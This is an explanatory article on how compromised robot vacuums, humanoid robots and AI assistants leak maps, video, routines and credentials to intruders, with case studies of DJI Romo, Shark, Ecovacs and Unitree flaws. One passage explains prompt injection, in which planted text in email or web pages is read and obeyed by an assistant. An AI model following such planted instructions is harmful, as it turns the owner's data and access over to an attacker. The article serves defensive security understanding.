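# How a compromised AI agent's cameras, maps, memory and tools become intelligence for an attacker

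## What an agent sees and stores, and what an intruder gains from it

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Examples include a robot that steers by camera and a language-model assistant with tools for reading mail and opening files. An agent's perception is everything it takes in: camera images, sound, range measurements, screen contents, and the files and messages it reads. An agent is useless without perception, so its makers and owners supply plenty of it, and an outsider who takes control of the agent can use that perception too.

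A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, needs a floor plan to clean well, and it draws one as it drives around. According to *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, a guide from the Australian consumer group CHOICE, the map lets the robot take an efficient route, lets the owner schedule particular rooms, and lets an app show which patches the robot missed.

A burglar could use the same floor plan. In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) had 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people with no criminal record carry out a mock burglary in a virtual neighbourhood. The burglars spent more time than the other groups in the areas with valuable goods and covered less ground there. Knowing where to go inside a house seems to be part of a burglar's skill, and a floor plan would give a beginner some of that knowledge.

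Most burglars do not plan that far ahead, though. Nee and Meenaghan (2006), in *Expert Decisionmaking in Burglars*, interviewed 50 experienced burglars and found that 45 had a predictable search pattern. They typically searched an area for a suitable house rather than starting from a known target. A burglar who chooses a house on the day has little use for a stolen plan of one address.

Knowing when a house is empty is worth more, and the police evidence for this is better. York Regional Police's *Public Warning of Cameras Used for Scouting Residential Break and Enters* describes two incidents in Vaughan, Canada, in which camouflaged cameras recorded homeowners' routines. The Los Angeles Times' *Burglars are hiding cameras in Southern California yards* (2024) reports the same method around Los Angeles, and law enforcement told the paper that it was not confined to any one US city. *Police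 link hidden camera in Lower Merion to South American theft ring* (Pitts, 2026) reports that police near Philadelphia recovered a small camera hidden in rock beside a home in June 2026. They linked it to a theft ring that they believe watches for empty houses, but had made no arrests. None of these reports involves a hacked device, but they are evidence that some burglars want this information enough to plant a camera. A compromised camera already inside the home would remove the need to plant one.

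A spy is interested in workplaces. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a humanoid robot in a factory reveals floor plans, the layout of restricted work areas, security arrangements and staff schedules. The burglar and the spy are both doing reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target to plan a further act against it.

### What control gives an intruder

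An agent is compromised when an outsider gains control of it, its account or the cloud service behind it. Exfiltration is moving data out to someone who should not have it. The data available to exfiltrate depends on the agent, but an intruder can gain four kinds of thing.

**Live sensing** is what the camera or microphone is picking up now. For an assistant, it is the screen or incoming messages. A sensor can also pick up more than its designers intended. Terp (2021), the University of Maryland's magazine, describes how Nirupam Roy and fellow researchers recovered speech from the readings of a popular robot vacuum's navigation laser, which was designed to measure distances. They could also identify the television programmes playing in the room.

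**Stored history** consists of recordings, maps and logs. An assistant may also have agent memory, which is the notes or records it keeps between sessions. Many assistants also use retrieval, which means fetching stored documents or messages and giving them to the language model to use in its answer. An intruder who gets in today can therefore learn about events from last month, or about a years-old contract that the owner has forgotten.

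An intruder gains **reach into other systems** through the agent's connections. *Vacuums in the Cloud* (Ullrich, Classen and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot vacuum sits inside its owner's home network, alongside other devices. An assistant's reach is usually wider, because its owner has given it passwords or access keys for mail, calendars and shared folders.

**Moving or redirecting the sensor** seems to be the gain that people think about least. *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study about social robots for the home, found that mobility was not a main concern for most participants. A few thought it made the other risks worse, and one imagined the robot going through a purse to look at the credit cards. Mobility does make them worse, because a robot with wheels can take its camera into a bedroom where the household has chosen not to put a fixed one. An intruder who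 can tell a software assistant to search a mailbox for a particular name can also choose where it looks.

### Routes to control

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 96 papers on robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems. It describes these robots as systems that include sensing, planning and motor control, the software that passes messages between them, and the cloud services, memory systems and external tools around them. It lists attacks on nearly all of these parts. An intruder who wants to see what the agent sees must get in through the device, the owner's account, the maker's cloud or the text that a language model reads.

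Anyone who can spend time alone with a device can gain access to it. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) examines an attack in which someone with legitimate but temporary access to a smart home, such as a controlling partner, a landlord, a short-stay guest or a burglar posing as a repairer, can keep a remote connection after leaving. Attackers can also get in through software flaws. Ullrich's team found weaknesses in two makers' robot vacuums, including in how the robots generated their secret keys, that gave an attacker complete control of the robots, both from the local network and through the cloud.

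The owner's account is often easier to get into. Authentication is the check on who is asking, and a stranger who types the right password passes it. Passwords leak in many ways, including through infostealers, which are malware that copies passwords and valuable files from a computer and sends them to the malware's operator.

Attacks on the maker's cloud tend to involve a different check, authorisation, which determines what a party is allowed to reach. A cloud service can correctly confirm that somebody is a paying customer but fail to check whether the camera they want to open is theirs. One such mistake exposes the whole fleet, meaning all the devices of one maker that depend on the same cloud service, so one person can reach many devices. Corbett (2026) reports in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* that a single software engineer reached around 7,000 DJI vacuums. Newer robots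 rely on the cloud even more. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) notes that many of the models that run them are too large to fit on board, so the robots send sensor data over a network and receive decisions back. An intruder on that path could intercept the sensor data or send movement commands.

Text is the newest and least intuitive route to controlling an agent. A language model receives its owner's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences carry the owner's authority. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the model reads and then follows as an instruction. The text might be in a web page or an incoming email, and retrieval can feed the email to the model even if the owner never opens it. The attacker needs no password. Control is partial, since the model may ignore the planted text and the attacker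 can reach only what the agent can reach, but an assistant connected to somebody's whole working life can reach a lot. Gong and colleagues describe robots in which a language model does the planning, so in principle prompt injection could work on them too.

### How much time an intruder can observe

A retention period is how long a system keeps what it has recorded. It gives a simple measure of an intruder's view:

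*period observed = retention period + time the intrusion goes unnoticed*

Suppose a home camera's maker keeps recordings for 30 days. An intruder gets in on 1 June, and the owner notices and shuts them out on 6 June. The intruder can immediately copy everything back to 2 May and then watch live for five days, for a total of 35 days of footage. If the maker kept recordings for only one day, the total would be 6 days, and if it kept none, 5. The table also includes a case where the owner takes longer to notice.

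| Recordings kept | Days observed if unnoticed for 5 days | Days observed if unnoticed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35 | 120 |
| 1 day | 6 | 91 |
| None | 5 | 90 |

Cutting retention from 30 days to one reduces the data available to the intruder by 29 days in either column. That is 83% of the total in the short intrusion and 24% in the long one. Deletion reduces only the stored data, so limiting the live view requires noticing the intrusion sooner or having the agent take in less. Taking in less is part of data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and sharing only the data a task needs. For example, a vacuum with no camera gives an intruder no pictures on any of the five days of the short intrusion.

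The sum is only as accurate as its retention figure, and the figure shown in an app may not be the real one. *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that the privacy policy of the vacuum maker Ecovacs allowed the company to keep storing and using recordings that customers had deleted in the app. Different types of data also need separate sums. Video may expire after a month while the floor plan stays until the owner resets the robot, and a year-old floor plan is still mostly right. The maker's retention schedule also doesn't apply to an intruder's own copy, and Gong and colleagues observe that exposed sensor data is hard to retract.

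Some home robots have to store information about a household because they are meant to adapt to it by accumulating experience. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), which proposes such robots, lists how long they should retain information as an open research question.

### Why observations add up

Counting days understates what an intruder learns, because observations reveal more together than they do separately. An intruder who reads in a log that a vacuum started at 9:10 on a Tuesday, just after the last phone left the house, can infer that the house was probably empty that morning. Twenty weekdays of similar entries let the intruder predict when it will be empty. The floor plan shows which rooms to go to, and a calendar from the owner's assistant could reveal a two-week trip to Spain. A record of a person's routines, built from many separate observations, is called a pattern of life. Intelligence services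 have compiled such records from hacked street cameras in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

Research on robot vacuums supports the example. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, monitored the internet traffic of a Roomba in an Oslo home and could recognise certain events without decrypting any of it. A cleaning run that starts automatically when the owner goes out suggests an empty house, while a press of the button on the robot means that somebody is in. They only eavesdropped on the robot and did not compromise it. They report that earlier work by Ullrich's team, which had fuller data, revealed owners' daily schedules, the size of their homes, whether they had pets and how many people lived there.

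An intruder sometimes needs to know how an agent works to interpret what it does. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (2018) describes a robot whose plan depends on whether a bedroom is occupied. Someone who sees only the robot's movements learns where it went, but if they also know the plan, they can work out whether someone is in the bedroom.

A map can reveal more about a home than it appears to. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, tested maps of simulated homes that marked only the floor space a robot could drive on, with no images or object names. Given a distorted copy of a map, their attack program identified which of 20 homes it came from 97% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A new map made by a robot in a real home on another day might be harder to match, because the test copies were altered versions of the same map. They also tried to infer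 whether each home contained privacy-sensitive objects, scoring the results on a scale from 0 to 1 on which always giving the most common answer earned 0.444. A program that used only part of the map's information scored 0.405, below that baseline, while one that could use the full layout, including the distances between points, scored 0.928. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test homes, but the gap is wide, and both programs worked from the same maps.

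### Demonstrated and exploited flaws

A flaw is demonstrated once researchers have shown that it is real, and exploited once there is evidence that somebody used it against victims. The weakness that let researchers recover speech from a vacuum's laser has been demonstrated, as have the weaknesses that Ullrich's team reported to the two makers, who then strengthened their protections. Neither account includes a victim. Someone who reaches strangers' devices and then alerts the maker has also demonstrated a flaw, even if they saw inside real living rooms.

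Researchers publish what they did and on which devices, so a demonstrated flaw is usually well documented, but this doesn't show how often attackers have used it. Accounts of exploited flaws come from police, companies and officials, who are sometimes anonymous, and these accounts can lack detail. Intruders have every reason to stay quiet, and victims may never find out.

A maker's statement that it has found no sign of misuse is only as reliable as its records. Gong and colleagues found that robots built on foundation models often lack unified records of what ran, what changed and when. Without such records, it can be hard to establish after an incident where the failure began or who was responsible. Deleting footage quickly need not make this worse, because a log of who opened a camera feed is separate from the footage. A maker can delete the footage after a day and keep the log for a year.

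## DJI and Shark robot vacuums, 2026

In 2026, the robot vacuum makers DJI and SharkNinja had to fix the same kind of flaw in their cloud services. In each case, an owner found that their robot's credential, the digital key that identifies it to the maker's cloud, also worked on robots in other people's homes. Both flaws were demonstrated, but there is no public evidence that an attacker used either one against a customer.

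### A game controller and 7,000 robots

The Romo is the first robot vacuum from DJI, a Chinese company better known for drones. It costs around $2,000 and has cameras and a microphone, partly so that owners can check on the house while away. At launch, DJI promised that the first use of the camera would require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), that the video would be encrypted in transit, and that owners could turn off remote viewing.

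Sammy Azdoufal, who lives in Barcelona and leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed* gives the fullest account of what followed. Azdoufal needed his own program to replace DJI's app, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He then connected to the servers using his own robot's credential. They should have given him access to only that robot, but about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

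Each robot sent a message roughly every three seconds with its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, how far it had travelled, what obstacles it had met and when it was going back to its charger. Azdoufal could also get a floor plan of the home, and the robot's internet address gave its rough location. He said he could watch live video, listen through the microphone and drive the robots.

A single status message reveals little, but a few weeks of them would show a household's pattern of life without any use of the camera. An internet address may reveal a home's town but not its street, which would have hindered a burglar. An intruder browsing the fleet would have had thousands of floor plans but no street addresses to match them to. Somebody who already knew the serial number of one household's robot could have singled out that home.

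Azdoufal is a software engineer, not a security professional. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) raises the concern that AI coding tools make such flaws easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit. This case supports that concern, although Azdoufal has more technical knowledge than a beginner.

### What The Verge checked

Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, watched a live demonstration on Tuesday 10 February. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages. Hollister wondered whether the AI tool had invented the robots, so he asked for a harder test. His colleague Thomas Ricker had been reviewing a Romo and supplied its 14-digit serial number. Ricker later wrote in his review that he had agreed to the experiment.

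Azdoufal needed only that number to find the robot and correctly report that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he had a floor plan showing the right shape and size for every room, even though he was in a different country. This is good evidence because a journalist chose the target and the person who lived there could check the answer.

The evidence for live video is weaker. Azdoufal opened his own robot's feed without entering its security PIN, then walked into view and waved. Gonzague Dambricourt, the technology chief of a French consulting firm, told The Verge that a read-only copy of the tool showed him his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired the robot with his phone. By the day of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras, microphones and steering, so Hollister could not test those on Ricker's robot. Azdoufal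 said he had tried them earlier with a friend.

DroneXL (2026) predicted that footage of him watching strangers' living rooms would appear in the US Congress, but The Verge's report doesn't describe him watching any strangers. DJI conceded that the flaw created a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video. The access was therefore very probably real, although no journalist saw it work on somebody else's robot.

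Reports of the case give different totals because they count different things, and none of the totals measures how many homes anyone looked into. The laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in those nine minutes, and "about 7,000" is the usual round figure for the vacuums. The count passes 10,000 if it includes DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, and TechSpot used that larger number in its headline. Power stations have no cameras, so 10,000 overstates the number of homes that could be seen. The 6,700 could be too low, since a robot that was switched off during those nine minutes would not have appeared.

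### DJI's account and Azdoufal's

DJI said in a statement to customers, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, that it found the fault in late January during a routine internal review. It said two independent researchers then reported the same fault through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. DJI told The Verge that it had sent out a first patch on 8 February and a second on 10 February, and that owners did not need to do anything.

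Azdoufal doesn't believe that DJI found the problem first. The dates don't show who did, because he and The Verge had both contacted the company before the demonstration, and a patch on 8 February is consistent with either account.

DJI's first public assurance was wrong. About half an hour before the demonstration, a spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the previous week. Thousands of robots then appeared on Azdoufal's screen. DJI later explained that the first patch had not reached all of its servers. By Wednesday morning, Azdoufal's program could not find any robots, including his own.

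DJI changed its wording on misuse. It first told The Verge that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Its later statement to customers dropped the exceptions, saying only that the activity was "primarily" researchers' testing and that DJI had found no evidence of misuse. Neither statement explained the potential exceptions. The first also seems to cover only live video, since Azdoufal had by then collected messages from thousands of robots that were not his. Both statements depend on DJI's own logs, which no outsider has reported checking. There is no known harm, but the evidence can't rule it out.

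The Verge reported that the data was readable as soon as Azdoufal connected, and DJI replied that its robots had always encrypted their traffic to the servers. Both can be true, because this kind of encryption protects data only between the robot and the server, which decrypts it. If the server then gives the data to any customer who connects, that customer can read it even though someone intercepting the traffic could not. DJI added that it stores data from Romos, including those in Europe, on servers in the United States. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, told The Verge that this does not stop DJI employees in China from reading it.

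The February patches did not fix every flaw. Azdoufal said that owners could still view their own robot's video without the PIN, and he reported another flaw that The Verge considered too serious to describe. DroneXL wrote on 17 February that at least one flaw remained and that DJI had promised a fix within weeks.

Azdoufal later shared an email in which DJI offered him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher but did not name the person or specify the finding, so the money may have been for the main flaw or for one of the others. DroneXL reports that in 2017 DJI promised Finisterre the same sum for finding exposed customer records, including passport scans, and then threatened him with legal action.

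### The Shark flaw

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought a Shark robot vacuum, made by the appliance company SharkNinja, then took it apart and extracted its credential. He needed physical access to the robot for that step, but he could do everything afterwards over the internet.

Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the arrangement to private inboxes. Each vacuum is supposed to receive instructions through its own inbox in the cloud, but someone using the credential from tokay0's robot could also send instructions to other vacuums' inboxes. If those robots had the vulnerable feature, the sender could take control of them. CyberInsider reports that tokay0 demonstrated this by using the first robot's credential to take over another Shark model he owned.

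The table compares the two cases by the kinds of access an intruder would have gained, with the evidence for each.

| Kind of access | DJI Romo | Shark |
|---|---|---|
| Live sensing | Video and sound. Azdoufal demonstrated video on his own robot | Video, on models with a camera. tokay0 demonstrated it on his own robot |
| Stored history | Floor plan. The Verge checked one against a reviewer's home | Home maps, which tokay0 found on the robots he tested |
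| Reach into other systems | DJI's power stations, on the same servers | The home's Wi-Fi password, in readable form |
| Moving the sensor | Azdoufal said he could. DJI had blocked it before the live test | tokay0 drove his own robot |

The Wi-Fi password is the only item that could have remained useful to an intruder after the repair. SharkNinja can change its cloud rules in a day, but a copied password keeps working until the household changes it. An intruder would have to be within range of the home's wireless network to use it, which limits the danger from distant strangers but gives much less protection against a neighbour or a former partner.

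SharkNinja rents its cloud from Amazon, which divides its data centres into separate regions. To estimate how many robots were at risk, tokay0 monitored one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of those, 673,816, or 44%, answered a probe in a way that suggested they had the feature he had used to control his own robot. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* stresses that he saw these devices respond and did not break into them. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) is more cautious and treats the link between the response and the vulnerable feature as his interpretation.

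The figure of 673,816 is an estimate of vulnerable robots in one region, and tokay0 wrote that the exact number was hard to establish. Shark robots in other regions would add to the total. He also found that another Shark vacuum, running older software, had a credential with tighter limits. Those limits stop a thief from using that credential to reach other homes, but they do not by themselves protect the robot from an attacker who has a looser one, and one loose credential is enough for a whole region.

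### Four and a half months to a repair

According to tokay0, he reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, told him on 27 April that it was reviewing it, and on 3 July promised to finish by 10 July. He also says it played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw needed an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The July deadline passed, and on 13 July, 134 days after his first report, he published. (Malwarebytes wrote that SharkNinja had known for more than six months, which does not fit these dates.)

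SharkNinja repaired the flaw on 20 July, a week after its publication, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). The company then told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the flaw, but did not explain what it had changed. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that attackers had used the flaw on customers. The week before the repair was still dangerous because tokay0 had publicly described the method, although CyberInsider reports that he withheld his working attack code.

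Security researchers usually report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. Azdoufal instead posted about his discoveries as he made them, and told The Verge that following the rules "would probably make this breach happen for a way longer time". The Shark case gives him some support, because tokay0 waited more than four months and got his repair seven days after going public. But the comparison is imperfect. DJI says it was already working on a patch before Azdoufal spoke up, and private reports that lead to prompt fixes seldom make the news. Publishing early also puts owners at risk, though they have no say in the decision and can do little to protect themselves except take the robot off the internet.

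### Images that stay on the machine

SharkNinja tells owners in its *Connected Devices Privacy Notice* (2025) that camera images "stay on your machine and are not accessed by SharkNinja". Nothing tokay0 published shows that SharkNinja broke this promise, but he was able to watch live video from a Shark robot over the internet.

The promise covers what the company does with images when everything is working normally. If SharkNinja never collects them, its employees cannot browse them, a court cannot order the company to hand them over, and a thief who copies its files will not find them there. None of this protects against someone who controls the robot, because that person can still get the live view from its camera.

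The promise also covers only pictures. In the same notice, SharkNinja lists Wi-Fi credentials, approximate location and the mapping data that the robot sends to the owner's app. It says it may keep personal information for six years after a purchase to honour the guarantee.

DJI's handling of floor plans raises the same problem. When the Romo launched in Europe in October 2025, DroneXL praised it for storing room maps on the robot rather than in the cloud, and DroneXL still called this a real protection after the flaw became public. Popular Science reports that DJI keeps some of the robot's sensor data on its servers. Local storage did little to protect the floor plan in The Verge's test, where Hollister watched Ricker's robot generate its map and transmit it at Azdoufal's request.

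A robot that can work without the maker's cloud avoids this problem. DJI has moved some way towards that. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* describes a mode for the Romo 2, planned for late 2026, that cuts the app's connection to the internet.

### The missing check

DJI's and SharkNinja's servers correctly authenticated Azdoufal and tokay0, who each presented a genuine credential from a robot they owned. But the servers failed at authorisation, which a service has to repeat for every request, and did not restrict either of them to their own robot.

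Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems and report weaknesses) at the security firm Finite State, told Rogerson that this is a common design mistake, in which developers broadly trust any party that has proved its identity. Owners who use the official app never notice the mistake, because the app requests access only to their own robot. It becomes visible when somebody writes a program that requests access to other people's robots.

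The mistake affects a whole fleet because every robot stays connected to the maker's cloud, so that owners can start their vacuums by phone when they are away from home. A flaw in the cloud's rules lets an intruder use those existing connections, whereas a flaw in one robot's own software would usually still leave the intruder needing a way to reach each home. The attack therefore costs the same however many homes it reaches. A Romo costs about $2,000, so one purchase gave access to 7,000 vacuums at less than 30 cents each.

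Dividing the cloud into separate parts can limit the damage. A Shark credential worked only in its own Amazon region, while Azdoufal, with a robot in Barcelona, could see devices on DJI's servers for the United States and China as well as Europe. Dividing by region still leaves many robots exposed together when a single region holds 1.5 million of them.

Centralisation makes the repair quick once the maker decides to act. DJI and SharkNinja could each correct the rules on their own servers without owners having to install anything. But until the maker acts, owners have no fix they can install themselves. Malwarebytes advised Shark owners to turn off remote control or disconnect the robot from Wi-Fi, which means giving up features they had paid for.

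The industry had years of warning. Threatpost (2020) reported that researchers at the security company Checkmarx had found a way to access the video stream of any Trifo vacuum in the world. This report came four years before the intrusions into Ecovacs vacuums and six years before the Romo case.

### What the Romo's certificates test

In a statement to customers written after the repair, DJI says that the Romo has three security certifications, but gives no dates for them. One is for ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for internet-connected consumer devices. Another is for EN 18031, which relates to EU radio equipment rules, and the third is the Diamond rating from the testing company UL Solutions. A buyer could reasonably take the list to mean that strangers cannot access the camera.

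ETSI's standard *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) sets out "high-level" provisions for devices and their interactions with associated services, such as a maker's cloud. It therefore addresses the connection where both flaws arose, but it deals mainly with the device. Kiwa, a certification company, says the standard does not cover the security of the phone app that operates a device, and offers to assess the app separately.

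Assessments against the ETSI standard can vary in thoroughness. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity, a testing company, describes an assessment that combines product tests with a review of documents and processes, covering topics including passwords, software updates, secure communications, personal data protection and the maker's procedure for handling reported flaws. *Consumer IoT*, from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), explains that the office published extra guidance because the standard and its test specification are generic and leave some aspects of testing open. The test specification is meant for both independent laboratories and manufacturers who assess their own products. In its statement to customers, DJI does not say who assessed the Romo against the standard.

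A product could do well on most of those topics and still have the flaw that Azdoufal found. The Romo encrypted its traffic, and DJI had a procedure for receiving reports and could update its robots automatically. A laboratory that examines one robot with one account will see that robot's data go to its owner. A tester can find the missing check only by using one customer's credential to request access to another customer's robot. Shuttleworth recommends confirming that each identity can reach only its own resources, and warns that testing the robot and the cloud separately can hide the danger. In the Shark case, three flaws might each have looked like a limited problem: a credential could be taken from a robot, the cloud accepted that credential too widely, and a robot would act on what it received.

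An assessor examines a product as it stands on a certain date, and the maker can change its cloud rules the next day without touching the robot. Something similar may have happened at SharkNinja. The older Shark software had tighter limits, which CyberInsider takes as a sign that the company introduced the mistake later, when it changed how it set up its devices.

DJI has promised more independent audits of the Romo and its app. To catch a repeat of this flaw, the auditors would need access to the live cloud service and two robots registered to different owners. They would also have to repeat the test whenever DJI changed its access rules.

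## Ecovacs vacuums, 2024, and Unitree walking robots, 2025

The flaws in DJI's and SharkNinja's clouds have no known victims, but in May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in at least three US homes. Two researchers had warned Ecovacs about weaknesses in its products five months earlier. In 2025, other researchers examined walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. They reported that one model regularly sent data to its maker and that a stranger nearby could take control of several models. News reports often treat these two findings as one, although they concern different data and need different remedies.

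### What the owners saw and heard

Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, was watching television with his family when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 began making a noise. Global News reports that he told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that it sounded like a broken-up radio signal with snippets of a voice. According to Futurism, he opened the app and found somebody else using the robot's camera and remote control.

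Swenson changed his password and restarted the robot. The noise came back, and this time he could hear a voice shouting racial slurs. He thought the voice might be a teenager's. PC Gamer reports that he then switched the robot off and kept it in the garage. He told the ABC he had worried about the camera catching his children or himself undressed.

In Los Angeles, intruders shouted abuse through the speaker of another Ecovacs robot. Five days later, intruders used one in El Paso, Texas, to shout slurs at its owner until the owner unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024) adds that the intruders drove robots to torment pets.

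Nearly all of this coverage repeats the ABC's interviews, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. The accounts are still credible, because owners in three states described similar events and Ecovacs confirmed a security breach. Nobody knows how many robots the intruders reached. The known harms are fright, abuse and loss of privacy, with no reports of burglary or blackmail.

These owners found out only because the intruders made a noise. Somebody recording the household's pattern of life would have kept quiet.

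### The Bluetooth flaw and the May intrusions

Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, the researchers who warned Ecovacs in December 2023, found more than one weakness. The most severe, according to Android Authority, was a Bluetooth flaw that could give an attacker complete access to a robot from more than 300 feet away. Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers protected their Bluetooth messages with the same secret key, so anyone with the key could control any of these robots within range.

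The ABC tested this flaw with the permission of an owner, Sean Kelly. His robot was in a fourth-floor office, and the reporter Julian Fell took it over from a park outside. Notebookcheck reports that Fell could see through its camera, and so could Giese, who was in Berlin. An attacker only has to be nearby once, because after the takeover the robot can send the pictures anywhere over its internet connection. Fell and Giese also gained access to the robot's logs and Wi-Fi credentials, and played a message to Kelly through its speaker.

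OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the test as an actual violation of the family's privacy. That label seems too strong, since Kelly had agreed to the test. The test is still good evidence that the flaw was real and that Ecovacs had left it open. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* notes that the company had known about the flaw since December 2023.

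The Bluetooth flaw probably does not explain the May intrusions, because somebody would have had to be near homes in Minnesota, Los Angeles and El Paso within a few days. Digital Trends reports that Ecovacs told the ABC it had detected a "credential-stuffing event" from a single internet address. In credential stuffing, attackers try passwords leaked from other websites, which works on people who reuse passwords.

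Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* points out that this explanation is incomplete. A four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the video feed and the steering controls, so the right password alone should not have given an intruder access to either. Giese and Luedtke had shown in 2023 how to bypass the PIN. A reused password and the PIN weakness together would explain what the owners saw, though nobody has published proof that the intruders used both.

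| | Bluetooth flaw | Account and PIN weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Near the robot, once | Anywhere |
| What the attacker needs | The key that the robots share | The owner's password and a way round the app |
| Who demonstrated it | Giese, then the ABC on Kelly's robot | Giese and Luedtke, for the PIN |
| Use against victims | None known | Probably the May 2024 intrusions |

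Swenson changed his password, which should have shut out anyone relying on the old one, but the slurs continued. Ecovacs' cloud may have left the intruder logged in. If so, the usual advice to change a password at the first sign of trouble would not have been enough.

### A PIN and a warning sound that an intruder can skip

The PIN failed because the phone app checked it but neither Ecovacs' server nor the robot did. The app asked for four digits and, if they were right, requested the video. This would stop a child who picked up a parent's phone, but not somebody who altered the app or replaced it with a program that requested the video directly. DJI's Romo later had a similar problem with its PIN.

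A server can enforce a PIN because the intruder does not control the server. With that enforcement, even a four-digit PIN would give useful protection. If the server locked the account after five wrong guesses, an intruder with a stolen password would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a PIN chosen at random from the 10,000 possible.

Notebookcheck reports that Kelly's robot played no warning sound when its camera came on. Software controls such sounds, so an intruder with full control of the software can silence them. Such an intruder can also keep a software-controlled warning light off, but not one wired directly to the camera's power. Even if a sound plays, nobody hears it when the house is empty, which is when a burglar would most want to look around.

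### What Ecovacs fixed

Ecovacs told the ABC that it had resolved the PIN issue. In October 2024, Asia Business Daily's *How the Robot Vacuum... Started Swearing When Given a Cleaning Command* reported that the company planned an upgrade for November, about half a year after the intrusions.

There is less evidence that the Bluetooth flaw was fixed. Its entry in GCVE's public catalogue, *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025), appeared 13 months after the researchers' warning. The entry lists every software version as affected, so owners cannot use it to tell whether a particular update fixed the problem.

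Giese, Luedtke and Chris Anderson reported three more flaws in the link between some Deebots and their base stations, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on them in May 2025. According to *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, two involved predictable encryption keys. The third was more serious, because a base station would install a software update without checking that it was genuine. CISA knew of no attacks using these flaws.

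Ecovacs handled this report better. It had updates ready for every affected model by July, and it thanked the researchers by name in its advisory, *Base station communication security issues of DEEBOT series products* (2025). But CISA's list of affected products does not include the Deebot X2, the model in Swenson's home, so the 2025 updates are not evidence that Ecovacs fixed the weaknesses behind the 2024 intrusions.

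### Unitree's Go1 and its open video service

Unitree makes humanoids and four-legged robots, often called robot dogs. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. That is far fewer than the 1.5 million Shark serial numbers tokay0 counted in one region, but many of the robots are in laboratories, where a camera might capture unpublished research.

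Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021, came with a remote-access service that owners had not been told about. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found the service online could, without logging in, see where the robots were and watch live video from those that were switched on and connected. Makris and Finisterre confirmed this on each other's robots and found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could also have been exposed at some point.

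Unitree shut the service down and said its newer models did not use it. In a statement that TechBullion reproduces, the company blamed hackers who illegally obtained a key from an outside cloud provider and used it to control customers' robots and see their video. The statement could describe a real attack on customers or just the researchers' tests, so it is weak evidence that attackers exploited the flaw.

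Some US politicians called the service an intentional breach of national security. Makris told Axios he could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had programmed the service badly. Unitree says the service existed so that owners could drive their robots remotely, which requires the robot to send back video. Because the service did not require a login, anyone else could access that video too.

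### What the G1 sent to its maker

The best-known claims about Unitree concern the G1, a humanoid that costs about $13,500. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* comes from Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics. The company took apart its own G1 and studied the robot's software and internet traffic. The robot encrypted its outgoing messages, so the company recorded them inside the robot before encryption.

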